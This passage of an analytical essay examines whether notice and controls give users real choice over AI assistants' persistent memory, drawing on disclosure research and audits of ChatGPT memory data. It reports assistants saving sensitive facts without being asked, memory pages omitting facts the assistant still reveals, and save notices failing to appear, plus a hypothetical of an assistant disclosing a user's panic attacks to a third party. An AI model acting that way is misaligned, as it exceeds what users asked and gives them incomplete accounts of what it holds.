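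Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about the conflict of interest, and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than guessers who didn't know.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who expect their advice to be discounted may exaggerate to compensate, and that advisers who have given fair warning may feel freer to mislead. Neither effect is inevitable. The advisers they studied were strangers with no reputation to protect, and Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they had to disclose it. An assistant is also unlikely to feel freer to mislead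 because it has given a warning, although the company that designs it might well feel that a warning in the help pages is enough.

The difficulty the guessers faced applies more readily to assistants. The guessers knew which way the advice was biased but had no good way to tell by how much. The woman is worse off when the assistant recommends the watch that tracks stress. Even if she knows that the assistant personalises its answers, she can't tell whether her remark about panic attacks made any difference, or whether it added fifty dollars or two hundred to the price.

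### Cognitive and structural problems

Solove (2012), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, argues that inattention only partly explains these failures. He distinguishes cognitive problems, which arise from how people take in information and make decisions, from structural problems, which even an attentive and clever person could not overcome. The cognitive problems include skipping notices, misunderstanding them and following the default. The structural problems are that too many organisations hold data for anyone to deal with them one by one, and that harm often comes from combining pieces of information that seemed innocent separately.

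Nouwens and colleagues studied cookie banners and found that most of the sites they examined listed the companies that might receive a visitor's data. The median list had 315 names. Where sites also described those companies, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, or 32 minutes of reading per site.

Rothchild (2018), a law professor, argued in a submission to the US Department of Commerce that reading every site's privacy terms would achieve little because they hardly differ. All 25 of the most-visited commercial websites in his study collected visitors' location, and 23 shared data with third parties. A reader who objected to one site's practices could find the same ones at the next. Rothchild added that even a site's operator can't tell users what will happen to their data, since brokers combine it with other records, draw inferences from the result and sell them.

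Persistent memory eases one of Solove's structural problems and worsens the other. A person with one assistant deals with one company, rather than the hundreds involved in online advertising, and she can at least ask it what it has stored about her.

Aggregation no longer needs a broker, because background synthesis is designed to combine remarks from many chats. The woman's panic attacks, her interest in a management job and her question about running watches were each unremarkable. Together they might support a guess about how she copes with pressure, which she would be unlikely to share with an employer. She could not have weighed that risk when she asked for a script without knowing what she would ask about months later.

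Solove calls this a dilemma because he doesn't want to leave every decision to regulators either. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) are less ambivalent. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they examine laws that require one party to inform another, in fields from lending to medicine, and conclude that mandated disclosure fails so regularly that lawmakers should stop using it.

They argue that mandated disclosure works only if three parties each do a difficult job well. Lawmakers must identify the information people need, companies must present it intelligibly, and people must read, understand and use it. Disclosures also tend to grow, because adding a warning after each scandal is easier than removing one, and they all compete for the same person's attention.

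Ben-Shahar and Schneider don't think simpler forms will make disclosure work, because shortening a form doesn't simplify the decision it describes. They think lawmakers like disclosure because it costs the government almost nothing and few people oppose it, and that it can displace rules that would do more good.

This is a strong case against expecting individuals to protect themselves by reading, but a weaker one against disclosure itself, partly because some disclosures have worked. McDonald and Cranor also point out that American companies once posted privacy policies voluntarily, but a published policy was enforceable because the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken promise as deception. A notice that no user reads can therefore still help a regulator or journalist hold a company to what it promised. That is a good reason to require notices about memory, but not to treat them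 as evidence that the user agreed.

### What better wording could repair

Better wording helps most when the text is the obstacle. Nouwens and colleagues cite research in which standard privacy labels, modelled on food labels, helped people find information faster and more accurately. A two-sentence memory notice inside the chat would remove most of the effort of reading. Better wording can also correct a specific mistake, such as the belief that closing a banner rejects cookies.

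Farronato and colleagues estimate that if everyone understood what closing a cookie banner did, the average user would be better off by about 20 cents a week. Letting users choose once in their browser, instead of on every site, would add about $3.70 a week, mostly by saving them time. These figures depend on how much a few seconds of attention are worth, and they leave out effects on other people.

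In a later summary of *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) estimate that the benefit of browser-level control is 150% greater than that of banning manipulative designs, which looks like a smaller advantage than their earlier figures implied. Under both sets of figures, they expect more benefit from changing how often people have to choose than from improving the design of each choice.

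Better wording would do little to fix several of these failures. A clearer notice wouldn't untick a pre-ticked box or add a missing "reject all" button. A clearer warning that their adviser gained from high guesses wouldn't have told the guessers how much to subtract. No notice can shorten a list of 315 companies or give people another site with better terms. Those failures call for different defaults, fewer requests or limits on what companies may do.

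Such changes rarely happen unless someone requires them. An early standard called P3P let websites publish privacy policies that a browser could read for the user. Nouwens and colleagues explain that it never caught on, partly because site owners found it too complex and no regulator pressed browser makers to use it.

The European Commission has since proposed letting people set their cookie preferences once, in the browser. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem* reports that in June 2026 member states proposed rejecting the idea because they feared it would cut the advertising income of struggling news and media companies.

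A single setting would work less well for memory, because users couldn't allow it for dinner plans but not for panic attacks, while asking about each item would tire them as cookie banners do. Anthropic's separate setting for sensitive topics is a sensible compromise, and because it is off by default, it protects users who have never read about it.

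## Where notice and controls have worked

Most of those failures involved text that people had to stop and read. In *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo (2011) agrees that privacy policies don't work but denies that this shows notice can't work. He argues that critics nearly always assume notice must consist of words or symbols, when people also learn from how a product behaves while they use it. Rumble strips, for example, alert drivers whether or not they saw the road sign.

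If that is right, the evidence so far counts against a bad way of informing people, but it doesn't show that properly informed people can't decide for themselves.

### Other ways to inform people

In theory, a privacy policy helps people compare services and pick one. Calo describes three kinds of notice that require less of them. A warning, such as "No lifeguard on duty" beside a hotel pool, alerts anyone there to a specific danger. A notification goes to a particular person who will lose a right or an opportunity unless she acts, such as someone entitled to join a lawsuit. A report gives a regulator or another expert detailed information that consumers don't need to read.

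Calo thinks lawmakers often choose the wrong kind of notice. When he was writing, American law gave weaker protection to messages that a company had stored for more than 180 days. Hardly anyone would learn this from a privacy policy, so he suggested warning people when a particular message was about to lose the stronger protection. Similarly, with persistent memory, a help page saying that an assistant may share sensitive information is much less useful to the woman than a warning that this reply to the organiser mentions her panic attacks.

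Calo describes a "visceral" kind of notice that needs no words. Old cameras clicked, so people nearby knew that someone had taken a picture. Phone cameras can be silent, and lawmakers in Japan and the United States proposed requiring them to click. Regulators worried that pedestrians couldn't hear electric cars, so they moved towards requiring an artificial engine noise. Calo expects people to tune out such signals less readily than a repeated message.

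Some of his other examples steer people more than they inform them. In one study he cites, people using an honour system paid for their coffee more often when there was a picture of eyes. The picture makes people feel watched when nobody is watching, whereas a camera's click accurately signals that someone has taken a photograph. A provider that wanted to respect users' judgement would have to use only accurate signals, such as a sound whenever the assistant saves a detail.

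Design can also mislead people. Calo describes an experiment in which people answered personal questions more honestly on a page headed "How BAD R U???", with a devil emoticon, than on a sober page with an official-looking seal. Preliminary results from his own work with Victoria Groom suggested that this was because people believed casual sites collected and kept less information. An assistant's chat window is also casual, so if Calo is right, using it may lead people to underestimate how much the assistant remembers, whatever the notice says.

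He also recommends showing people what a company has done with their own data, instead of describing in general what it might do. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, let people testing new features review the collected data before it was sent. Google let users see the guesses it had made about them to choose advertisements. The memory summaries in today's assistants work in much the same way. Calo concedes that people should ideally learn a service's rules before using it, but argues that someone who can see what is happening can at least leave or stop sharing.

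He goes too far in claiming that sceptics must show that no form of notice could work, since nobody can test every possible design. But it is fair to ask sceptics to look at good notices as well as bad ones.

### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, apps could track anyone who hadn't found the setting and turned it off. The system, called App Tracking Transparency, displays a box with two buttons, one to allow tracking and one labelled "Ask App Not to Track". App makers choose when the box appears and can add a line explaining their reasons, but they can't redesign it or show it again to someone who has refused. Unless the user agrees, Apple withholds the phone's advertising identifier, a number that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps.

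Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, measured the effect using an advertising platform's records of billions of ad impressions in 19 countries. In the United States, the trackable share of impressions on Apple devices fell from 73% just before the change to 18% in the period from October 2021 to March 2022. On Android phones, which had no such prompt, it stayed at about 94%. Indonesia had the smallest fall of the 19 countries, at 24 percentage points.

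On the last day of the study, 46% of adult users in the United States (weighted by the number of ads they see) had switched off tracking requests for all apps at once. Of the remaining users whom an app asked, 64% refused.

Other published figures vary widely, partly because they count different people. *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT*, a news item from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives an early estimate that only 4% of American mobile users were opting in. The measurement company Adjust reports that 35% of users who saw the prompt in the second quarter of 2025 agreed, close to the 36% implied by Kraft and colleagues' figures. IT Brief UK reports another company's 2025 figures of just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany. Between a third and a half of people who see the prompt therefore seem to agree to tracking, and a ban would have overruled their choice.

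App makers also found it hard to persuade people to allow tracking. DeGiulio, Lee and Birrell (2021), in *Ask App Not to Track*, had 950 people install a news app that showed a copy of Apple's prompt, and varied the line explaining the request. Of those promised better ads, 42.3% allowed tracking, compared with 42.2% of those warned of less relevant ads. Hinting that the app might start charging made no significant difference either.

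The purpose of the tracking did matter, since 50% agreed to tracking for better articles but only 35.7% agreed to tracking for ads elsewhere. DeGiulio and colleagues attribute the weak effect of wording to the standard format. That is plausible, but only about a hundred people saw each version, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Also, few of the participants probably meant to keep the app.

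Kraft and colleagues estimate that the prompt cut American publishers' advertising revenue from Apple users by 21%. They calculated this from the higher price of trackable ads, not from publishers' recorded losses, and one of the three authors runs an advertising technology company. They also summarise *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig and colleagues, 2022), a study of 1,759 British apps in which the share able to read the identifier fell from 50.8% to 24.7%. Many apps could still collect enough information about a device to recognise it without the identifier, so some people who refused tracking may have had less protection than they thought.

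Apple wasn't neutral either, because it sells advertising itself. Chen (2026), in *Apple is forced to stop favoring its own apps*, reports that a German competition authority objected to prompts that favoured Apple's apps over other companies'. Tsai (2026), in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, quotes the writer Nick Heer, who noticed that Apple puts the refusal button at the top when another company asks to track people and at the bottom when Apple asks about its own personalised ads.

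Apple has agreed to remove "possibly discouraging symbols and wording" in Germany. Rijo (2026), in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*, reported in September that apps would also be able to ask again a year after a refusal. So some of the 64% may have been responding to Apple's wording. But people were free to agree, and a few words seem unlikely to account for most of a 55-point fall.

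### Loans, chemicals and restaurant grades

Calo suggests requiring lenders to calculate exactly what a loan will cost each borrower. Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse (2011) tested something similar in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*, a field experiment at an American chain of payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. Some customers saw how the fees add up in dollars if they keep renewing for several months. They borrowed less over the following months than customers who didn't see this, but the effect was modest and most still borrowed.

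The borrowers already knew that the loans cost money, but at the lender's counter they saw the total cost in dollars of a mistake that people tend to make two weeks at a time. A similar disclosure could help users of AI memory, because its effects also build up from small steps that seem harmless.

Disclosure can also change what companies do, even if consumers ignore it. California's Proposition 65 makes businesses post a warning wherever people may encounter chemicals known to cause cancer or birth defects. Calo thinks the warnings are nearly useless, because people don't know what to do about them. But companies had to find out whether they were using the chemicals, and some discovered they didn't need them. The makers of Liquid Paper, a correction fluid, changed its formula.

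In Los Angeles, restaurant hygiene improved after an ordinance required restaurants to post their hygiene scores. Factories released less toxic waste after a federal law made them publish the amounts. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other causes may have contributed. Companies can also weaken a disclosure's effect, as a New York sandwich shop did by using its "B" grade as the first letter of "Best restaurant in town".

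These cases support requiring AI companies to disclose what their memory systems infer and keep. A company that had to publish how many health-related inferences it holds would first have to count them, and might decide that it didn't want them. The cases give much weaker support to the argument that users' awareness makes memory legitimate, because Liquid Paper became safer even for people who had never heard of Proposition 65.

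### Telling people why they see an ad

Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, come closest to testing how people respond when a company explains a particular use of their data. They first asked 149 people to rate 30 ways of choosing ads on Facebook. People objected more to ads based on information from other websites than from the same site, and more to ads based on what a company had inferred about them than on what they had stated.

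They then tested whether these judgements affected how people responded to an ad. After browsing a list of films, 449 people saw an ad for an online bookshop and rated their interest in it from 1 to 7. The average was 3.87 among people given no explanation for the ad, 3.56 among those told it was based on clicks on the same site, and 2.83 among those told it was based on clicks on another website. The difference between the first two averages could be due to chance.

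In a similar experiment with 348 people and an ad for an art gallery, interest averaged 2.96 with no explanation, 3.10 when people were told the ad was based on what they had stated, and 2.52 when they were told it was based on what the company had inferred.

In reporting these results, The Intercept wrote that people were "24 percent less likely" to be interested in one case and 17 percent less interested in the other. Those percentages are drops in an average rating, so they don't show how many people changed their minds. The differences are moderate, but impressive for a single sentence beside an ad. People read it, noticed where the information came from and responded accordingly, as defenders of awareness say they can.

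The distinction between stated and inferred information roughly matches the one between a memory the user asked the assistant to save and a conclusion drawn by background synthesis. If people feel the same way about assistants, they will accept "you told me this in March" more readily than "I worked this out from forty of your chats". They may feel differently, since an inference that helps someone plan a holiday is more welcome than one used to sell her something.

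Kim and colleagues also ran two trials on real websites where members of loyalty programmes spend their points. On one site, 12% clicked on recommended items under the heading "Recommended based on what you've shared with us", compared with 8% under "Recommended" alone. So an honest explanation can be good for business, but only when the truth is acceptable. Leslie John, one of the researchers, told The Intercept that firms have a disincentive to reveal "unsavory information flows". The researchers wrote the explanations used in the laboratory, but a company would write its own.

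### Conditions for success

The cases in which people used the information themselves have much in common, although nobody designed these cases to test a shared theory. Apple's prompt has nearly all of the following features.

- People face one clear choice. An iPhone user allows an app to track her or doesn't, and each app's prompt looks much like the last.
- The question comes when the answer matters, as with the payday borrowers who saw the fees while taking out a loan.
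- The harm is one that people recognise. Most people know what it is to be followed around, or to owe more than they expected.
- Refusing costs little or nothing. Apple doesn't let an app remove features for people who refuse tracking.
- Someone other than the party that gains from a "yes" enforces the answer. An app can't simply ignore a refusal, because Apple holds the identifier.

A list drawn from a few successes is only a rough guide. Payday borrowers who need rent money can't easily refuse a loan, which may be why the information had only a modest effect. In the ad experiments, people could refuse only the product.

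Enforcement probably matters more than listing it last suggests. Cookie banners also present a simple choice at a sensible moment, but each website designs its own banner and profits from agreement. Apple controlled both the design and the enforcement of its prompt, instead of leaving them to the companies that wanted the data, and far fewer people agreed by accident.

### The case against paternalism

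These results strengthen a moral argument for awareness and controls. People who skip a privacy policy are declining to spend an evening reading a document they can't change, which doesn't show that they can't manage their own affairs. When they are asked a question worth answering, many of them answer it, and their answers differ.

A ban on remembering health information would ignore those differences. If people know what the assistant keeps and can change it, there is something disrespectful about a lawmaker deciding for all of them.

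ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, published in May 2026, is a current statement of this view. ITIF is a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, and its president, Daniel Castro, who wrote the report, prefers America's lighter regulation to Europe's. He argues that people gain autonomy from tools that help them act in a complicated world, as well as from being left alone. In his view, someone with millions of products to choose from and little free time has more real choice if software remembers what she likes. Repeatedly asking her permission makes her less autonomous, he argues, because it uses up the attention the software was supposed to save.

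Castro also thinks the public tends to panic about new uses of data and then get used to them. When shops were trying out radio tags in the 2000s, activists called them "spy chips". Similar tags now open hotel doors and pay road tolls, and the mass tracking the activists feared hasn't broadly happened. Castro concludes that policymakers should "regulate harmful outcomes, not memory, learning, or personalization itself".

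The point about attention is a good one, and anyone who wants an assistant to ask before each use of each memory has to answer it. The argument from popularity is weaker, because people can value a personalised service enough to keep using it without accepting everything the company does with their data. Castro adds that they stay free to override a recommendation, as a driver can ignore a suggested route, but a driver can see the road when deciding. The woman could have applied for the management job anyway, but she didn't know that the advice to look elsewhere was influenced by a remark about panic attacks.

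ITIF favours personalisation, but it doesn't claim that awareness and controls are enough, either. Regardless of what users have agreed to, it wants companies to answer for demonstrable harm and to let users take their stored profiles to a competitor, so that memory doesn't lock them in. It also counts manipulation among the practices that deserve closer scrutiny.

Not every such duty is paternalistic, either. Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good. When the assistant told the organiser about the panic attacks, the woman had not made a choice about sharing that information, so there was no choice to override. A duty to ask her first would have let her decide.

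### How memory compares

People can currently refuse memory fairly easily, because most who switch it off lose only some convenience. Refusing may become harder as assistants take on longer tasks.

Better design could give users a clear choice at the right moment. A provider could ask separately about keeping a remark, using it in advice and passing it on to other people, and ask each question only when it becomes relevant. The message to the organiser is close to an ideal case. The assistant could ask, "This reply mentions your panic attacks. Send it, or take that out?" The user gets a single question just before the harm would happen, about something anyone would recognise, and loses nothing by taking the sentence out.

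That works because users would rarely see the question. Apple's prompt doesn't tire people as cookie banners do, because it covers one practice and doesn't reappear after a user declines. A provider would have to ask only about health and similar topics, disclosures to other people, and actions that are hard to undo, and not about routine details such as a user's vegetarian dinners.

The career advice is much harder to fix with notice and controls. Nobody could have asked the woman about this use of her panic attacks when she mentioned them, because the job hadn't come up yet. A note in the advice about what it relied on would have helped, but people have no everyday experience of an old remark biasing an otherwise sensible answer, as they do of being followed or overcharged. Background synthesis makes the problem harder still, because there may be no single remark to identify.

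Enforcement is the hardest part of these controls to apply to an assistant's memory. Apple can enforce a user's refusal because it controls the app's access to the identifier. No third party has similar control over the assistant, because the woman types the remark directly into the company's own service. That company writes the notice, stores the memory, decides when to use it, and benefits if she leaves memory on.

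Apple's tracking prompt wouldn't cover an assistant's memory even on an iPhone, because companies can still track what people do within their own apps. A regulator or outside auditor could check whether a deleted memory is gone, but neither can withhold the data from the company as Apple does. Until someone makes such checks, a user who refuses memory has to trust the company to comply, even though it would have preferred her consent.

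## What users know about what is remembered

Few published figures show how many users know that their assistant has a memory. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, surveyed 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini. They sent the ChatGPT users to their memory settings, then asked whether they had known about the feature and whether they planned to remove anything from it. The answers would resolve much of this uncertainty, but the paper is about how personalisation changes a model's responses to test questions and doesn't report them.

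### Four ideas of how memory works

Interviews give some idea of what people get wrong. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mostly about ChatGPT, and sorted their beliefs into four mental models.

In the first model, memory is a buffer that lasts as long as one chat. One participant thought it "can only be maintained in the same dialogue window". People who believe this may open a new chat to make ChatGPT drop a bad instruction.

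The belief was correct for assistants without persistent memory, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants mixed up different kinds of memory. With ChatGPT's memory on, though, it is probably the most harmful of the four mistakes. A user who believed it would mention her panic attacks to get a script, close the window and assume that ChatGPT would not remember them.

In the second model, the assistant is trained further on conversations, so a private remark might appear in an answer to a stranger. ChatGPT's memory doesn't work that way, but the worry has some basis, because OpenAI may separately use chats and memories to improve its models unless users turn that off. Someone with this belief is likely to be careful about what she types, so the mistake does her less harm.

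The third model, in which the assistant actively processes what people tell it, is closest to the truth. A participant with a background in software engineering thought ChatGPT extracts the points it needs and puts them in a separate "memory", which is roughly how saved memories work. Others admitted they didn't understand the memory function, which Zhang and colleagues count as the fourth model. One participant wasn't sure it existed, and another, who did AI research, had never used it.

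Some of this ignorance is harmless. People can drive without being able to explain an engine, and the participant who said "I don't know how it works" may have known that ChatGPT remembers things. The belief that memory lasts for only one chat matters more because it concerns what will happen to a user's remarks, not just how memory works.

All 18 participants were between 19 and 27, most were highly educated, and the paper doesn't report how many held each belief. So the study shows that these mistakes occur, but not how common they are. Older or less educated users might do worse, though anyone interviewed today has had longer to get used to memory.

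Even people who know that memory exists can be wrong about its contents. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes how its reporter asked ChatGPT to draw a portrait from what it remembered. The picture included a wedding ring, although the reporter was no longer married.

### What ChatGPT saved on its own

European law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed records that 80 regular ChatGPT users, recruited through the research platform Prolific, had requested under this right and donated. The records logged each time ChatGPT wrote a saved memory, so the researchers could read both the memory and the user's message just before it.

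They found 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the 80 people. To see who had initiated them, they searched the preceding messages for terms such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained an explicit request. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled the memories by content. The table averages the totals over the 65 people who had memories, and the categories overlap.

| Kind of memory | Total | Average per person |
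|---|---|---|
| All saved memories | 2,050 | 31.5 |
| Explicitly requested | 84 | 1.3 |
| Containing personal data | About 574 (28%) | 8.8 |
| Containing health, religion or other data that the GDPR specially protects | About 144 (7%) | 2.2 |
| Containing psychological information | About 1,066 (52%) | 16.4 |

The requests came from just 25 people, so the other 40 had memories without having asked for any.

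The two larger categories, personal data and psychological information, are both defined broadly. Read literally, the GDPR's definition of personal data covers any information about an identifiable person, which would include nearly all the memories stored about a user. GPT-4o evidently applied the definition more narrowly, and its labels matched the researchers' only 74% of the time. Agreement was much higher for psychological information, at 93%, but that category covers anything about a person's mental states, and 73% of the memories in it recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals.

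Only 14% of the psychological memories recorded emotions, about two per person, but some of the examples are intimate. One described a user's "fear of failure", particularly about major career decisions. A note like that could have steered the woman away from the management job.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, carried out a larger audit of ChatGPT histories, which people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria donated in February 2026. Of 1,057 users, 766 had memories, totaling 7,051 entries. The researchers searched for commands in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings. By their count, ChatGPT had saved 95.36% of the entries automatically.

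Dash and colleagues could easily have missed some requests, because the search terms they list are all in English and 30 of their 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. It is reassuring that another audit's multilingual search in other countries produced almost the same result.

The averages differ more, at about nine entries per person in Zaman and Hoque's study and 32 in Dash and colleagues'. The studies' methods may partly explain the gap. Zaman and Hoque appear to have merged all the notes from one conversation into a single entry, while Dash and colleagues recruited people with at least 100 conversations each.

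In the two groups, 15 of the 80 people and 291 of the 1,057 had no memories. Some of them may have switched memory off, which would suggest they were aware of it, but neither study establishes how many did.

### Unrequested and unwelcome memories

Keyword matching finds only explicit commands. Someone who writes "I'm allergic to nuts, so keep that in mind" clearly wants ChatGPT to remember it, but a search for "remember" or "save" would miss the request. Other people never think to ask ChatGPT to remember something, but are pleased when it does. In one of OpenAI's examples from the feature's launch, a parent mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish and later gets a jellyfish in a party hat for the birthday card. Several people Zhang and colleagues interviewed also looked forward to not having to repeat themselves.

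The 96% figure therefore shows only who started the saving. We don't know how many of the memories users knew about or would have deleted, because users weren't asked in either audit. Zaman and Hoque go beyond their evidence when they describe ChatGPT as building a medical profile without "active user intent or consent", since they found only that there was no command to save the information.

The figure still matters for awareness, because a person who asks for a memory knows that it exists. For the other 30 or so memories, she has to notice a message when each one is saved, look through the list later, or guess.

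A defender could say that users only need to be able to guess what is remembered. Patients know that their doctor takes notes without knowing every line, and ChatGPT users who understand that the assistant keeps useful details can roughly guess which ones. This is reasonable if the notes are accurate and the choice of what to keep is fairly predictable.

To test whether memories were faithful to what users said, Dash and colleagues calculated what share of the words in each memory also appeared in the user's history. The average was 84%. They report this as 84% of memories being "directly grounded" in what users said, but word overlap doesn't quite measure that. The history also included ChatGPT's own earlier memories, so a false memory could make a later one look well grounded. When they compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%.

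In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o compared each memory with the same history and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The last two groups amount to about three doubtful memories per person, but the true number is lower because some memories came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. One user had asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. A new acquaintance would probably make more mistakes, but users can correct only the mistakes they find.

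The claim that users can predict what ChatGPT will remember is harder to defend. In conversations where it saved anything, ChatGPT saved roughly one memory for every eleven messages. A user who understood the general practice would still have had trouble telling which messages it had kept something from.

### Sensitive facts

OpenAI said at the launch in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information, such as health details. Its help page *Your Year with ChatGPT*, still online in September 2026, told users that the company had trained ChatGPT not to remember such information unless they explicitly asked.

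The donated records don't fit that description well. About 144 of the memories that Dash and colleagues examined contained specially protected data, but users had requested only 84 memories of any kind. Even if all 84 were sensitive, ChatGPT must have saved at least 50 or so sensitive memories unprompted, assuming GPT-4o's labels are roughly right. More than a third of the participants had a memory about health.

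Although "trained not to" is not a guarantee and 7% is a small share, a user who relied on the sentence would have thought her panic attacks were safe to mention, and she might well have been wrong.

Zaman and Hoque focused on health. They had a language model assign each conversation and each memory entry a category of health information and a privacy risk score from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). They report 141,229 conversations without health information and 38,165 with it, which is 337 more than their total of 179,057. The model probably assigned 337 conversations a health category but scored them as no risk, because 37,828 conversations scored 2 or higher, and adding those to the 141,229 gives exactly the reported total.

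That error is trivial among 179,057 conversations, but the same inconsistency is serious among the memories. The model put 2,899 entries, or 41%, in a health category, yet scored only 1,291, or 18%, above no risk. Most of the 2,899 were in a category for details such as age, gender and occupation, which people often give as background to a medical question. The 18% figure is safer to use.

Zaman and Hoque argue that memory amplifies privacy risks because it turns passing symptoms into permanent traits. In one example, altered to protect the user, ChatGPT recorded that someone "experiences a persistent dry cough". The cough may have cleared up within two weeks, but the note stayed in the present tense. This is a real problem, and a note that ChatGPT can bring into any later chat may do more harm than a line left in an old one.

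High-risk items made up about 3.6% of both the conversations and the memory entries. The share with any health risk was slightly lower in memory (18%) than in the conversations (21%), so these totals don't show that memory selects for risk.

These figures are also a problem for OpenAI, because sensitive facts should have been clearly rarer in memory than in the chats if its training had kept ChatGPT away from them. The comparison is rough, since a long conversation is more likely to contain a sensitive detail than a short note is. Still, it gives little sign that ChatGPT either sought out or avoided health information.

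### "You're in control"

The Columbia Journalism Review, in CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), counted the phrase "You're in control" five times in OpenAI's documentation about memory, and contrasted it with the finding that users had requested only 4% of their memories. (The article also describes the 28% of memories with personal data as sensitive under European law. The figure for sensitive data is 7%.)

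In its February 2024 announcement, OpenAI told users they could ask ChatGPT to remember something "or let it pick up details itself". But in April 2025 it added an update to the top of the same post that described saved memories as ones "you've asked it to remember". The people in these audits had asked for about one in twenty-five of their saved memories.

Whether the slogan is false depends on what control means. Users mostly didn't decide what went into memory, but they could remove entries from it, even though they hadn't written them. OpenAI can fairly say that it meant this second kind of control, since the surrounding text is largely about deleting memories and switching the feature off. But being able to delete memories gives users little control if they never check what is stored. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed had turned memory on and never looked at the page for managing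 it.

### The "memory updated" message

OpenAI responded to this problem with a message shown when a memory is saved. In September 2024, after feedback from early users, it announced that ChatGPT "now lets you know when memories are updated". Users could hover over "Memory updated" and click through to the list. This is close to the notice Calo recommends, because it comes at the right time and concerns the person's own data. If it worked every time, a user could know about each of her 32 memories without having asked for any of them.

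When Zaman and Hoque tried the feature themselves, they found that the message didn't always appear when ChatGPT saved a memory. They don't report how many times they tested it or how often it failed, and the donated histories couldn't show what had appeared on users' screens, so someone should follow up on this observation. In September 2026, OpenAI's help page on the year-end review still said that ChatGPT tells users when it saves or updates a memory.

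Even occasional failures would matter, because people learn to rely on a signal. A driver whose fuel light usually works may be worse off than one who has no light and checks the gauge. If someone has seen "Memory updated" after mentioning her diet but doesn't see it after mentioning panic attacks, she will naturally assume that ChatGPT hasn't kept the second remark.

The message also covers only the saving of memories, not their use. One interview participant complained that ChatGPT announces what it adds to memory but not which memory it is using. OpenAI has since added a list of sources that may appear below a personalised answer and can include, for example, the past chat or saved memory behind it. OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped a response.

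### What the newer systems show their users

Both audits examined saved memories. Zaman and Hoque open their paper with a quotation about dreaming, OpenAI's background synthesis, but they collected their data four months before the new architecture launched. Neither audit shows what that system has inferred about any user.

For a more recent study, *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) set up free accounts in June and July 2026 for two fictitious people on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika. In ordinary conversations, each person disclosed about 83 personal facts without asking the assistant to remember them. The researchers then deleted the chats but left memory in place, and compared what the memory page displayed with what the assistant revealed when asked about each fact.

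ChatGPT's memory page displayed about 40% of the facts, but ChatGPT revealed 71% of them at least once when questioned. Gemini and Copilot displayed none but revealed 30% and 35%, respectively. (Google did not release Gemini's memory summary until November.) For Claude, both methods turned up the same share of the facts, about a quarter. Across all five assistants, the share shown on the memory page was on average 21 percentage points lower than the share revealed by individual questions.

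When asked the general question "What do you remember about me?", ChatGPT mentioned 31% of the facts and Claude only 6%, so a Claude user would have learned far more from the list than from Claude's answer.

Two invented people are a small sample, and OpenAI was replacing ChatGPT's memory during those same weeks. Some of what ChatGPT disclosed may also have come from deleted chats it could still access, rather than from a hidden part of its memory. The difference hardly matters to the user, because either way ChatGPT had information about her that its memory page didn't show.

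An ordinary user can't really apply the method that found the missing facts. Jarin and colleagues knew what to ask because they had written the biographies. The woman would have had to ask ChatGPT whether it remembered her panic attacks, but she had forgotten mentioning them.

Outside researchers now face a similar difficulty. As far as Zaman and Hoque could tell in September 2026, the data users can export from ChatGPT no longer included memory entries. Both audits relied on those entries, so nobody can currently repeat them on the system that replaced saved memories.

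## Whether memory controls give users control

Suppose the woman does remember the chat about her talk, and wants the assistant to forget her panic attacks. Her remark about them may be in the original chat, in a saved memory or profile, in later chats where it came up again, and in copies the company keeps for its own purposes. Each control covers only some of these places.

Some controls erase a remark from storage, while others keep it but stop the assistant from using it. Use matters for the career advice, because a remark that never reaches the model can't influence its answer. Storage matters if she is worried about who else might read the remark, such as a hacker, an employee or a court.

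### Viewing and correcting

A user can see what ChatGPT remembers by opening a summary in the settings. OpenAI says this summary may omit details that are less relevant, that come from sources it doesn't display individually, or that are "unsuitable for the summary". OpenAI doesn't define "unsuitable". If the term covers health details, the summary may omit the information the user most needs to check.

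A user who corrects the summary changes what ChatGPT remembers, but the chat with her original words stays in her history, and background synthesis may read it again. In Claude, a correction to a topic applies to every later conversation.

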